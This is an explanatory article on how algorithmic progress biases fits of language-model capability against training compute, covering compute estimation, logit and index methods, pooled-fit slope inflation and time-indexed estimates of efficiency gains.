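# How algorithmic progress distorts fits of AI capability to training compute

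## What is a compute–capability fit, and why does a model's release date matter?

A compute–capability fit is a line or curve that relates how well AI models perform to the amount of arithmetic used to train them, called training compute. Researchers plot a collection of models, with training compute on the horizontal axis and some measure of capability on the vertical axis, and draw the line or curve that passes closest to the points. They use it to forecast what a larger model will do, or to judge whether a given model is better than its compute would suggest. Most of this work concerns language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

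Release date matters because the models on one plot often span several years, during which developers also learned to train models better. A 2025 model tends to outscore a 2022 model trained with the same compute. If the newer models also used more compute, a single line fitted to all of them combines the effects of compute and better training, and the plot doesn't show how much each contributed.

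### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers seldom publish the total, but outsiders can often estimate it from the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

The usual rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing one token through a model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 operations. Training then runs the calculation backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much, so another 4. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token:

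training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines, in an example reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, use the same calculation for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and get 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

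The rule is approximate because it leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text a model handles at once. It also normally covers only initial training, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied afterwards. A bigger problem is that the inputs for closed models are guesses. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. For large proprietary models, they rely on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they warn are very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch has not missed a larger run, the GPT-4.5 figure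 is at least eight times too high.

An eightfold error in compute is bad but not fatal on these plots, because the compute axis is logarithmic. Equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 10^23 to 10^24 takes up as much room as 10^24 to 10^25. This makes the plots easier to read. Among the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues study, one at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, and an ordinary axis would crowd nearly all of them at the left edge. A better reason to use a logarithmic axis is that the returns to compute also come per multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, anywhere in the range they tested. A power law like this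 is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

### One experiment, or many published models

Kaplan's line came from a controlled experiment. The team trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on text from one web collection, using the same basic architecture and nearly the same training procedure. A model's architecture, data and training procedure together make up its recipe. Because the recipe barely changed, the team could attribute the difference between a small run and a large one to scale.

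Few groups can afford to repeat this at the sizes that matter, and the model families that companies release (such as Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) usually have only three to five members. So researchers pool models that other people trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assembled 77 models from 21 families. Within each family whose compute they could establish, their main capability measure rose linearly with the log of compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation, though a close fit is easier to get with so few points per family. The lines differed between families because some recipes turned compute into capability more efficiently.

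A fit across published models is therefore much looser than a scaling law from a laboratory. In Mertens and colleagues' data, compute, release period and developer together account for about 53% of the variation in transformed scores. Even after adjusting for developer and period, they find that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th.

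One response is to fit the upper edge of the scores instead of the middle. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) define this edge as the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute do not exceed. They wanted to estimate what a developer could attain with a given compute budget and good tuning after the initial training. For 10^24 FLOP, the edge is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The edge is also more regular than the scores of models without that later tuning, among which they often found a model trained with more compute scoring below one trained with less.

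### From scores to a straight line

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Scores must fall between 0 and 100%, but the log of compute can keep rising, so a straight line fitted to raw scores will eventually predict scores above 100%. Actual scores tend to follow an S-curve, which is flat while the test is far too hard, steep in the middle and flat again near the top.

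The standard remedy is to pass each score through the logit, which is the inverse of the S-curve:

logit(y) = ln( y / (1 − y) )

Here y is the score as a fraction, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The logit stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, adds 0.75, while going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41. Researchers often correct for guessing first, so that 25% on a four-option test counts as zero.

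Some direct evidence supports the S shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares an S-curve with a power law for the pass rates of models in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and finds the S-curve much more stable. However, the plain logit sets a ceiling of 100%, which is wrong for a benchmark with errors in its answer key. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the ceiling from the data.

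After the transformation the fit is an ordinary straight line:

logit(score) = intercept + slope × log10(compute) + residual

Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That is enough to lift a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Their intercept, −21.1, is the predicted logit score of a model trained with a single operation. This value isn't useful by itself, but comparing intercepts is. If two groups of models have the same slope, the difference between their intercepts is the vertical distance between their lines. Mertens and colleagues allow a different intercept for each developer and each release period.

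A model's residual is its actual score minus the score the fit predicts, with both expressed in logits. For Llama 2 70B, the log of compute is 23.92, so compute and intercept give −21.10 + 0.789 × 23.92 ≈ −2.22. The fit adds 0.54 because it is a Meta model and nothing for its release period, since 2023 up to September is part of the baseline. The prediction is then about −1.69, or a score of 16%. The model actually scored 30% after the correction for guessing, which is −0.84 as a logit, so its residual is about +0.85. In terms of compute, this residual means that a Meta model exactly on the fitted line would have needed about twelve times as many operations to score as well.

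### Joining benchmarks into an index

A single benchmark is rarely useful for long enough to plot progress over several years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the leading models score near the maximum. A benchmark can't distinguish between models if it is much too hard or too easy for all of them. In the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score very highly on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

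Their solution was to put many benchmarks on one scale, and it underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model gets a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

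where σ is the S-curve, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models that took several benchmarks tie the scale together, since their results show which tests are harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a model needs about 13 more index points to climb from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, it needs about 35.

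Epoch estimates all these numbers together. The original paper used least squares on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The current index uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. It includes only models with at least four scores that are neither close to zero nor close to perfect. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

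The index calculation uses neither compute nor release date. If it assumed that bigger or newer models were better, the index could hardly serve as evidence that they are. Since the index already accounts for the S-curve, no further logit is needed, and one can fit capability = k × log(compute) + b directly, where k is the slope and b the intercept.

Using a capability index means assuming that one number can describe a model. This assumption mostly holds, but Ho and colleagues show that Anthropic's Claude models do better than their estimated capability predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires reading images. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would inflate a model's index value.

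### Better methods, and why they travel with compute

Algorithmic progress is any change in training method or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) expresses it as a ratio, so that one algorithm is twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. This ratio is the efficiency multiplier, and effective compute is actual compute times the multiplier. For example, if an old recipe needs 30 units of compute to reach a given performance and a new one needs 10, the multiplier is three, and the new recipe's 10 units count as 30 units of effective compute. A figure for effective compute means little without the reference year or recipe it is measured against.

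On a plot, the horizontal distance between an older line and a newer one shows the multiplier. If the lines are parallel, the multiplier is 10^(vertical gap / slope), so a vertical gap of 0.79 at a slope of 0.79 gives a multiplier of ten. If they are not parallel, the multiplier varies with the capability level at which it is measured.

Now suppose that drivers buy a better engine and a bigger tank every year. Someone who plots distance against fuel without accounting for the better engines will overestimate how far a litre takes a car. The engine is a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome and also changes along with the supposed cause.

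Something similar has happened with language models. The training compute of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Among the top five models, the total increase is roughly 10,000-fold. At fivefold a year, a frontier model has about 125 times the compute of its predecessor three years earlier, and it also benefits from three more years of accumulated technique. In their Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues call this correlation between compute and technique a common obstacle to separating their effects. Smaller models help because developers keep releasing them, so a new model can be compared with an older one that used the same amount of compute.

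The release date matters more for some kinds of test than others. Zhang and colleagues fitted their upper edge to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. For four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models under the edge stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, the edge kept moving up. But most of their periods are only three months long, so an edge that holds from one period to the next could still move a lot over several years.

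The relationship between compute and capability matters to lawmakers because some laws set thresholds in compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and attaches extra duties to such models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain that compute is attractive as a measure because developers can estimate it before they train a model and outsiders can check it. They also concede that better algorithms keep yielding more capability from less compute. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a fixed level of capability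 only as long as the relationship between the two doesn't change.

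## How does pooling several years of models bend the line?

A pooled fit is one line or curve fitted to models from several years without adjusting for release date. It is usually too steep, because the newer models in the pool tend to have both more compute and better recipes. The size of the error depends on how strongly compute and recipe quality correlate within the pool.

### Where the extra slope comes from

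Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute:

capability = b × (log10 C + log10 A)

C is training compute, and A is the efficiency multiplier relative to a reference recipe. b is the gain in capability from ten times the compute when the recipe stays the same, which a developer needs to know before scaling up an existing recipe. The formula assumes that a better recipe multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. This may well be false, but it simplifies the algebra.

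An analyst usually has estimates of C and none of A, so A drops out of the fit. The least-squares slope is the covariance of capability and log C (how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the variance of log C (how widely it spreads). Since capability has two parts, so does the covariance:

Cov(capability, log C) = b × Var(log C) + b × Cov(log A, log C)

Dividing by the variance gives

fitted slope = b × (1 + Cov(log A, log C) / Var(log C))

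The fraction is how many orders of magnitude efficiency rises, on average, with each order of magnitude of compute. If it is zero, the pooled fit recovers b no matter how much recipes have improved, and the improvement appears only as scatter around the line. The slope is too high if models with more compute also have better recipes, and too low if the best recipes are mostly in small models.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A larger sample doesn't remove it; it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong slope. The obvious fix is to add release date to the fit, though some bias can remain if developers within the same year differ in both compute and technique.

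### Two constructed examples

The models in the following examples are invented. In the extreme case, the pool contains a single frontier model for each year. Compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so log C rises by 0.699 a year and log A by 0.477. The fitted slope is therefore too high by a fraction of 0.477/0.699, or 68%.

The points in this example lie exactly on a straight line, so the fit accounts for 100% of the variation and the plot shows no sign of the error. If Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute is the true one, the pooled slope would be 1.33. For a model that scores 50%, the pooled line predicts 79% after a tenfold increase in compute, but the same recipe would actually reach 69%.

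Real pools also contain small models, which reduce the distortion. The next example has four yearly cohorts of equal size with the same growth rates. Compute within each year varies with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and every model in a cohort has the same recipe. This spread is plausible, since the 1,321-fold range between the 5th and 95th percentiles in Mertens and colleagues' data would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.95 orders of magnitude if the distribution were bell-shaped.

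Yearly growth contributes 0.61 to the variance of log C, and the spread within years contributes 1. The covariance of log A and log C is 0.42, all of it from growth over time. The fitted slope is therefore too high by 0.42/1.61, or 26%. The table shows the average model in each cohort, in units where b = 1, so a tenfold increase in compute raises capability by one unit.

| Cohort | log10 compute, relative to year 1 | log10 efficiency, relative to year 1 | Actual capability | Pooled line | Average residual |
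|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| Year 2 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 1.32 | −0.15 |
| Year 3 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.35 | 2.20 | +0.15 |
| Year 4 | 2.10 | 1.43 | 3.53 | 3.08 | +0.44 |

The newest cohort sits on average 0.44 units above the line, as if its models had 2.8 times their actual compute. The residuals drift upward by about 0.30 a year. An analyst who read this drift as the rate of algorithmic progress would conclude that efficiency doubles each year, when in the example it triples. The pooled fit includes the rest of the progress in its slope. An upward drift of newer models from a pooled line is therefore a sign of algorithmic progress, but the size of the drift understates it.

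Even this fit looks good, accounting for 94% of the variation in capability. Extending the pool to eight years at the same rates raises the inflation to 49%, and further years push it towards 68%. Restricting the pool to similar models also raises the inflation. With a spread of half an order of magnitude within each year, four cohorts give an inflation of 48%. Keeping only the leading models to get a cleaner plot removes the small models that helped to separate compute from technique.

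The size of the distortion also depends on the assumed threefold growth in efficiency. Ho and colleagues' central estimate in the Rosetta Stone paper is sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. At sixfold, the slope in the extreme case would be more than twice what it should be.

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* contains a real pooled fit of this type. It plots METR's measurements of task length against Epoch AI's compute estimates. Task length here means how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Ten times the compute went with tasks about five times as long. If that slope were inflated by 26%, the gain with a fixed recipe would be about 3.6-fold, and at 68% it would be 2.6-fold. The plot can't be used to tell which is closer.

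### When the pooled line works and when it fails

A line with a biased slope can still forecast well. In the extreme example, next year's frontier model has five times the compute and three times the efficiency of this year's, the same increases as in every earlier year. The line was fitted to models that improved at these rates, so its forecast is exactly right. Someone who only wants to predict how good next year's best model will be can do well with a pooled fit as long as both growth rates hold.

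The pooled line fails for models whose compute and technique come from different years. In the extreme example, it predicts that the year 4 recipe, trained with year 1 compute (125 times less), would do no better than the original year 1 model. In fact it does as well as the year 1 recipe would with 27 times that compute. The year 1 recipe, scaled up to year 4 compute, falls short of the line by the same amount and would need another 27 times as much compute to reach it. In the example with four full cohorts, both errors are smaller, equivalent to a factor of about 10 in compute.

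Published fits underrate some newer, smaller models. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) fits training compute to scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science questions. Above 10^24 FLOP, the fitted score rises about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's accompanying data put the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a score of 33%. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, used about 10^24 FLOP and scored 42%. At the fitted slope, GPT-4 should have scored about 16 points higher than DeepSeek-V2, but it scored 9 points lower. GPT-4's compute is a rough estimate, but even at the lower end of Epoch's range, its predicted lead would be 11 points.

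Newer models do not always score higher in these data. DeepSeek LLM 67B, from January 2024, scored 21%, against 25% for Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, with practically the same compute. Both scores are close to what guessing would give on a four-option test, so they are weak evidence about either training recipe. Denain nevertheless finds that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones with equal compute, both on GPQA Diamond and on hard mathematics problems. The fit also has to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because outsiders have no usable estimates of their compute.

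Frontier models can leave the line too, if either growth rate changes. Relative to a line already fitted, a new model's residual differs from its predecessor's by

change in residual = b × (change in log A − s × change in log C)

where s is the fraction from the derivation, 0.68 in the extreme example. With fivefold compute and threefold efficiency, the two terms cancel. If compute merely doubles in a year while efficiency still triples, the new model lands 0.27 units above the line, as if it had almost twice its actual compute. If compute stops growing altogether, it lands 0.48 units above. A tenfold jump in compute with no change in recipe puts the model 0.68 units below, as if it had only a fifth of its compute.

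This makes the residuals of frontier models easy to misread. A run of models above the line may look like faster algorithmic progress when compute growth has slowed. A disappointing large model may look like evidence that scaling has stopped working, although b is unchanged and only the forecast was too high.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Growth in the training compute of the best models slowed after GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the following two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have increased by a factor of 56 over that period. The fivefold rate describes the largest training runs, which didn't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly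 beat its competitors.

Capabilities still kept rising. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, which uses different units from the current index, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and OpenAI's o3 scores 2.51, a gain of 0.91. Epoch names o3 as one of the models below the threefold mark. Among Llama models with the same recipe, tripling compute raises the score by about 0.18, and even a slope 68% higher would raise it by only 0.31.

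GPT-4.5 is closer to the opposite case, a jump in compute with less change in technique. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow puts its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Ho and colleagues estimate its capability at 2.09, a gain of 0.49 over GPT-4. The Llama slope predicts a gain of about 0.39 from ten times the compute, and a slope 68% higher predicts 0.65. GPT-4.5 therefore improved somewhat more than compute alone would suggest, but less than the steeper slope predicts. tmychow gets a similar result from eight Llama 3 models released within eight months of each other. Extrapolated from GPT-4, their trend either predicts GPT-4.5's capability correctly or slightly underestimates it.

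These comparisons depend heavily on guesses about GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues find GPT-4.5 less compute-efficient within OpenAI's range than Llama 2 70B was within Meta's, but they assume a compute figure that is probably at least eight times too high. At their slope of 0.79, an eightfold overestimate would by itself lower GPT-4.5's residual by about 0.7 logits.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of training compute failing to predict capability. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and another such step would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-5 a capability score of 2.65, which is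 0.56 above GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI is right, any line that rises with compute will rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, the reverse of their measured order.

A gap of 0.56 is about what the frontier gained in an average year, by Ho and colleagues' estimate. At the average Llama slope, it corresponds to 28 times as much compute, but the slopes of the individual Llama generations give multiples from about 16 to more than 100. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, contributed to the gap. The figure for GPT-5 also comes from its high reasoning setting.

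This comparison counts only the compute used in the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, so a broader count might reverse the order. Epoch also expected the dip to be temporary. OpenAI had found large gains from post-training, which until then had used only a small share of the compute. Once post-training takes up a large share, expanding it further requires more training compute overall.

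### Owen's pooled curves and later tests

Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* deliberately pools models. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) describes Owen's approach as an S-curve that relates each benchmark score to total training compute. In the best-performing versions of that approach, every model family has the same intercept and slope, which means that A in the derivation is the same for every family.

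Such a curve is useful because it can forecast the performance of a model from a developer that has not released anything yet. Maia Polo and colleagues call it "less accurate but more generalizable" than a fit that uses information about the family. Ho and colleagues recount that Owen's paper also found a difficulty unrelated to recipes: forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Scores on the flat part give little indication of how fast the curve will rise later.

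Maia Polo and colleagues tested a pooled curve like Owen's against alternatives on 12 benchmarks, using data from 30 model families. They held out all but the smallest model in one family at a time, then predicted the scores of the held-out models. Their own method gives each family a separate intercept, which they interpret as its efficiency in converting compute into skill. It also treats parameters and training tokens as separate inputs instead of multiplying them into a single FLOP figure. It often had lower errors than the alternatives.

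For some benchmarks, though, a version of their method with one shared intercept did nearly as well. So part of the apparent difference between recipes in a pooled fit may come from how developers divided compute between model size and data. The test is also easier than real forecasting because it holds out model families rather than the latest years, so the fit can use data from models released after the ones it predicts.

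Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem differently, by predicting a model's performance on new tasks from its scores on standard benchmarks, which already reflect the quality of its training recipe. But the model must be trained and tested first, so the method can't be used to predict what a larger training run would achieve.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives more direct evidence of the shift between cohorts. The paper fits 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and includes a term for whether each was trained before or after November 2023. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without that term, a pooled fit would have absorbed these differences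 in its slope or left them in its residuals.

The gap almost vanished once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same additional training on tasks like those in the tests. They conclude that the newer models gained their 7 and 19 points mainly from more practice at that kind of task, which is a much narrower improvement than a generally better training recipe. The bias in a pooled fit of the original scores is the same either way, because it depends only on whether the newer models' advantage correlates with their compute.

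## Can a time term separate compute from efficiency?

A time-indexed fit adds release date to the relationship between compute and capability, either as a steady trend or as a separate intercept for each period. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a simple version, the before-and-after term. If the date term captures the gains from better training recipes, the compute slope measures the effect of compute alone, and the date term measures how fast recipes are improving.

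A time term can in principle separate the effect of compute from that of efficiency, but the available data separate them only roughly. The two main fits that include a time term imply that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. Reasonable changes to the formula or the sample can move that estimate below twofold or above tenfold.

### Adding the year to a scaling law

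In their 2024 paper on algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues adapted a method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for computer vision. They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to its limited data. A, B, α and β are constants.

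Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, Y, counted from a reference year Y0:

effective N = N × exp( g_N × (Y − Y0) )

effective D = D × exp( g_D × (Y − Y0) )

A newer model counts as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D when actual compute stays the same. It doubles every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves in the same time.

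The fit estimates how much each error term shrinks per year and how much it shrinks as N or D grows. Each growth rate is the first estimate divided by the second. In the preprint, the yearly terms are 0.004 for parameters and 0.036 for data, and the exponents α and β are 0.068 and 0.040, so the growth rates are about 0.06 and 0.90. Together they give a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months, close to the preprint's median of 8.4 months.

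The data cover over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues measured performance by how well a model predicts three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They took most of the results from earlier papers and kept at most three models per paper in the main fit, so that a few large studies would not dominate. They estimate that the compute required to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

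### How certain is the eight-month figure?

Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months in their preprint and a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the NeurIPS version. As yearly factors, the range widened from 1.8–5.3 to 1.5–64. A 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% interval, so the stated uncertainty grew even more than a direct comparison of these ranges shows.

The interval widened mostly because the conference version's headline interval pools estimates from all the formulas that Ho and colleagues compared, while the preprint's covers only the uncertainty within one preferred formula. (The pooled interval is labeled 90% in the abstract and 95% in the main text.) In the conference version, the preferred formula alone gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3, about as wide in relative terms as the preprint's. The preprint already included a similar range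 from its ten best formulas, 1.5 to 17.6 months, but not in its abstract.

The wider interval is the better guide, because the data give little reason to prefer one formula. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 variants by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred variant accounted for about 91% of the variation in the omitted results, and variants in which the exponents change over time accounted for 88 to 91%. These results therefore don't show whether progress multiplied the value of compute equally at every scale or made the loss fall faster with scale. Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of the very short halving times at the bottom of the range.

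The fit also can't show whether developers learned to use parameters better or data better. In the preprint's appendix, the intervals for both yearly terms include zero, and when one estimate is higher, the other tends to be lower. Their combined effect is better determined, so the halving time for compute is statistically significant even though neither term is.

A constant yearly rate is also a simplification, because the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, was a large single step when it arrived in 2017. In the conference version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimate its gain at 9.6-fold (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. When they dropped the transformers from the data to see how fast everything else had improved, the estimated doubling time was too noisy to be useful, with a 90% interval from −11.7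 to 8.0 months.

The date term also absorbs anything else that changed over the years. Newer models take in longer stretches of text, which makes the next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly drop in loss from this change may have been 10 to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. Researchers may also have come to test models in more favourable ways. Ho and colleagues think this can't explain much, because a year of progress lowers perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by around 10%, more than they would expect from changes in evaluation.

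### How much came from compute?

Ho and colleagues estimate the relative contributions of compute and algorithms in two ways. The simpler one extrapolates the halving time. It implies that better algorithms were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute then accounts for close to 60% of the growth in effective compute. But no comparison in their dataset shows an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold figure extrapolates beyond anything they observed.

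The other way uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages how much adding each factor lowers the predicted perplexity, across all possible orders of adding the factors. By this method, more compute and data produced 60 to 95% of the gains, and algorithms produced 5 to 40%. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the share from algorithms fell after compute growth accelerated around 2018.

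Efficiency's share also depends on which models one compares. In the conference version, efficiency accounts for 24% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The paper presents these figures as illustrations because they use only the central estimates of the fit. If the fit overestimates the contribution of compute, the Shapley values will also overestimate it.

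### Why date and compute are hard to pull apart

Compute and technique have improved together, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes the two as "tightly coupled". When two explanatory variables rise together, statisticians call them collinear. A regression that includes both can still find a best fit, but the estimates become unstable because many different combinations of coefficients fit almost equally well.

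The invented pool with one frontier model per year shows the extreme case. Its compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, so capability rises by 0.699 + 0.477 = 1.176 units a year. A fit with a compute slope and a yearly trend only has to satisfy

slope × 0.699 + yearly effect = 1.176

Every row of this table does so, and every row fits the data perfectly.

| Compute slope | Yearly effect | Implied efficiency gain per year |
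|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 5.9-fold |
| 1.00 (true) | 0.48 | 3-fold |
| 1.20 | 0.34 | 1.9-fold |
| 1.68 | 0 | none |

The last row is the pooled fit. Adding the date makes the true answer one of the possible fits, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the others.

Variation in compute among models of the same age can separate the effect of compute from that of efficiency. Once a fit has a separate intercept for each year, the slope depends only on comparisons within years. With the same number of models and the same noise, halving the spread of compute within each year doubles the standard error of the slope. Smaller models therefore provide most of the information about the slope, since frontier models from the same year are few and tend to be similar in size.

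Any error in the slope then passes into the efficiency estimate. With one intercept per period, and leaving developers aside, the relationship is

log10(multiplier) = (gap in average score) / slope − (gap in average log compute)

where both gaps are between the newer and the older period. The slope appears in a denominator and the multiplier is an exponential, so modest errors in the slope produce large errors in the multiplier.

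The method also assumes that the slope from small models holds for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* casts doubt on this, because its experiments attribute only a minor share of the efficiency gains to improvements that work equally well at every scale. A date term also doesn't help if developers working in the same year choose how much compute to use based on how good their methods are, an objection the economist Parker Whitfill has raised to this kind of estimate.

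### A separate intercept for each period

Mertens and colleagues use benchmark scores instead of loss, and intercepts instead of a smooth trend. Their equation for the 809 models is

logit(MMLU-Pro score) = constant + β × log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

β is the slope, δ the effect of the release period, ν the effect of the developer, and ε the residual, which they call the model effect. The periods are October 2022 to September 2023, which serves as the baseline, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025.

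Because multiplying compute by M adds β × log10(M) to the logit, a period effect of δ corresponds to an efficiency multiplier of

M = 10^(δ / β)

For the latest period, δ is 0.692 and β is 0.789. Their ratio, δ/β, is 0.877, so a model from the first period would have needed 10^0.877, or 7.5, times the compute to match one from the latest. The midpoints of the two periods are 19.5 months apart, so the compute needed to match a given model fell about 3.5-fold a year, a little faster than Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold.

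The two estimates measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Ho and colleagues' trend includes every improvement that occurred over time. Mertens and colleagues give each major developer its own intercept, so their estimate of 7.5 covers only the progress that developers shared. If a more efficient company enters the field, its advantage counts as a developer effect. The estimated developer effects are large, with DeepSeek using compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

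The 809 models are also not independent of each other. Most are variants made by further training an existing model, and 211 base models account for 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data. Mertens and colleagues generally assign a variant the training data of its base, so a version of Llama 2 that a developer improved and uploaded in 2024 would count as a 2024 model with roughly the compute of the 2023 original. The period effect therefore includes better methods for improving existing models as well as for training new ones.

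The estimate also depends on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the same method gives an 11-fold gain from shared progress over the same period.

### What the other estimates in the table imply

Mertens and colleagues also report an effect of 0.702 for the middle period, slightly higher than the latest period's 0.692. That corresponds to a multiplier of 7.8, so, taken literally, efficiency rose almost eightfold in the 10.5 months between the midpoints of the first two periods and then stayed flat for nine months. The standard errors, 0.18 and 0.13, allow for some further gain. Still, the rate of 3.5-fold a year averages a jump and a plateau, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

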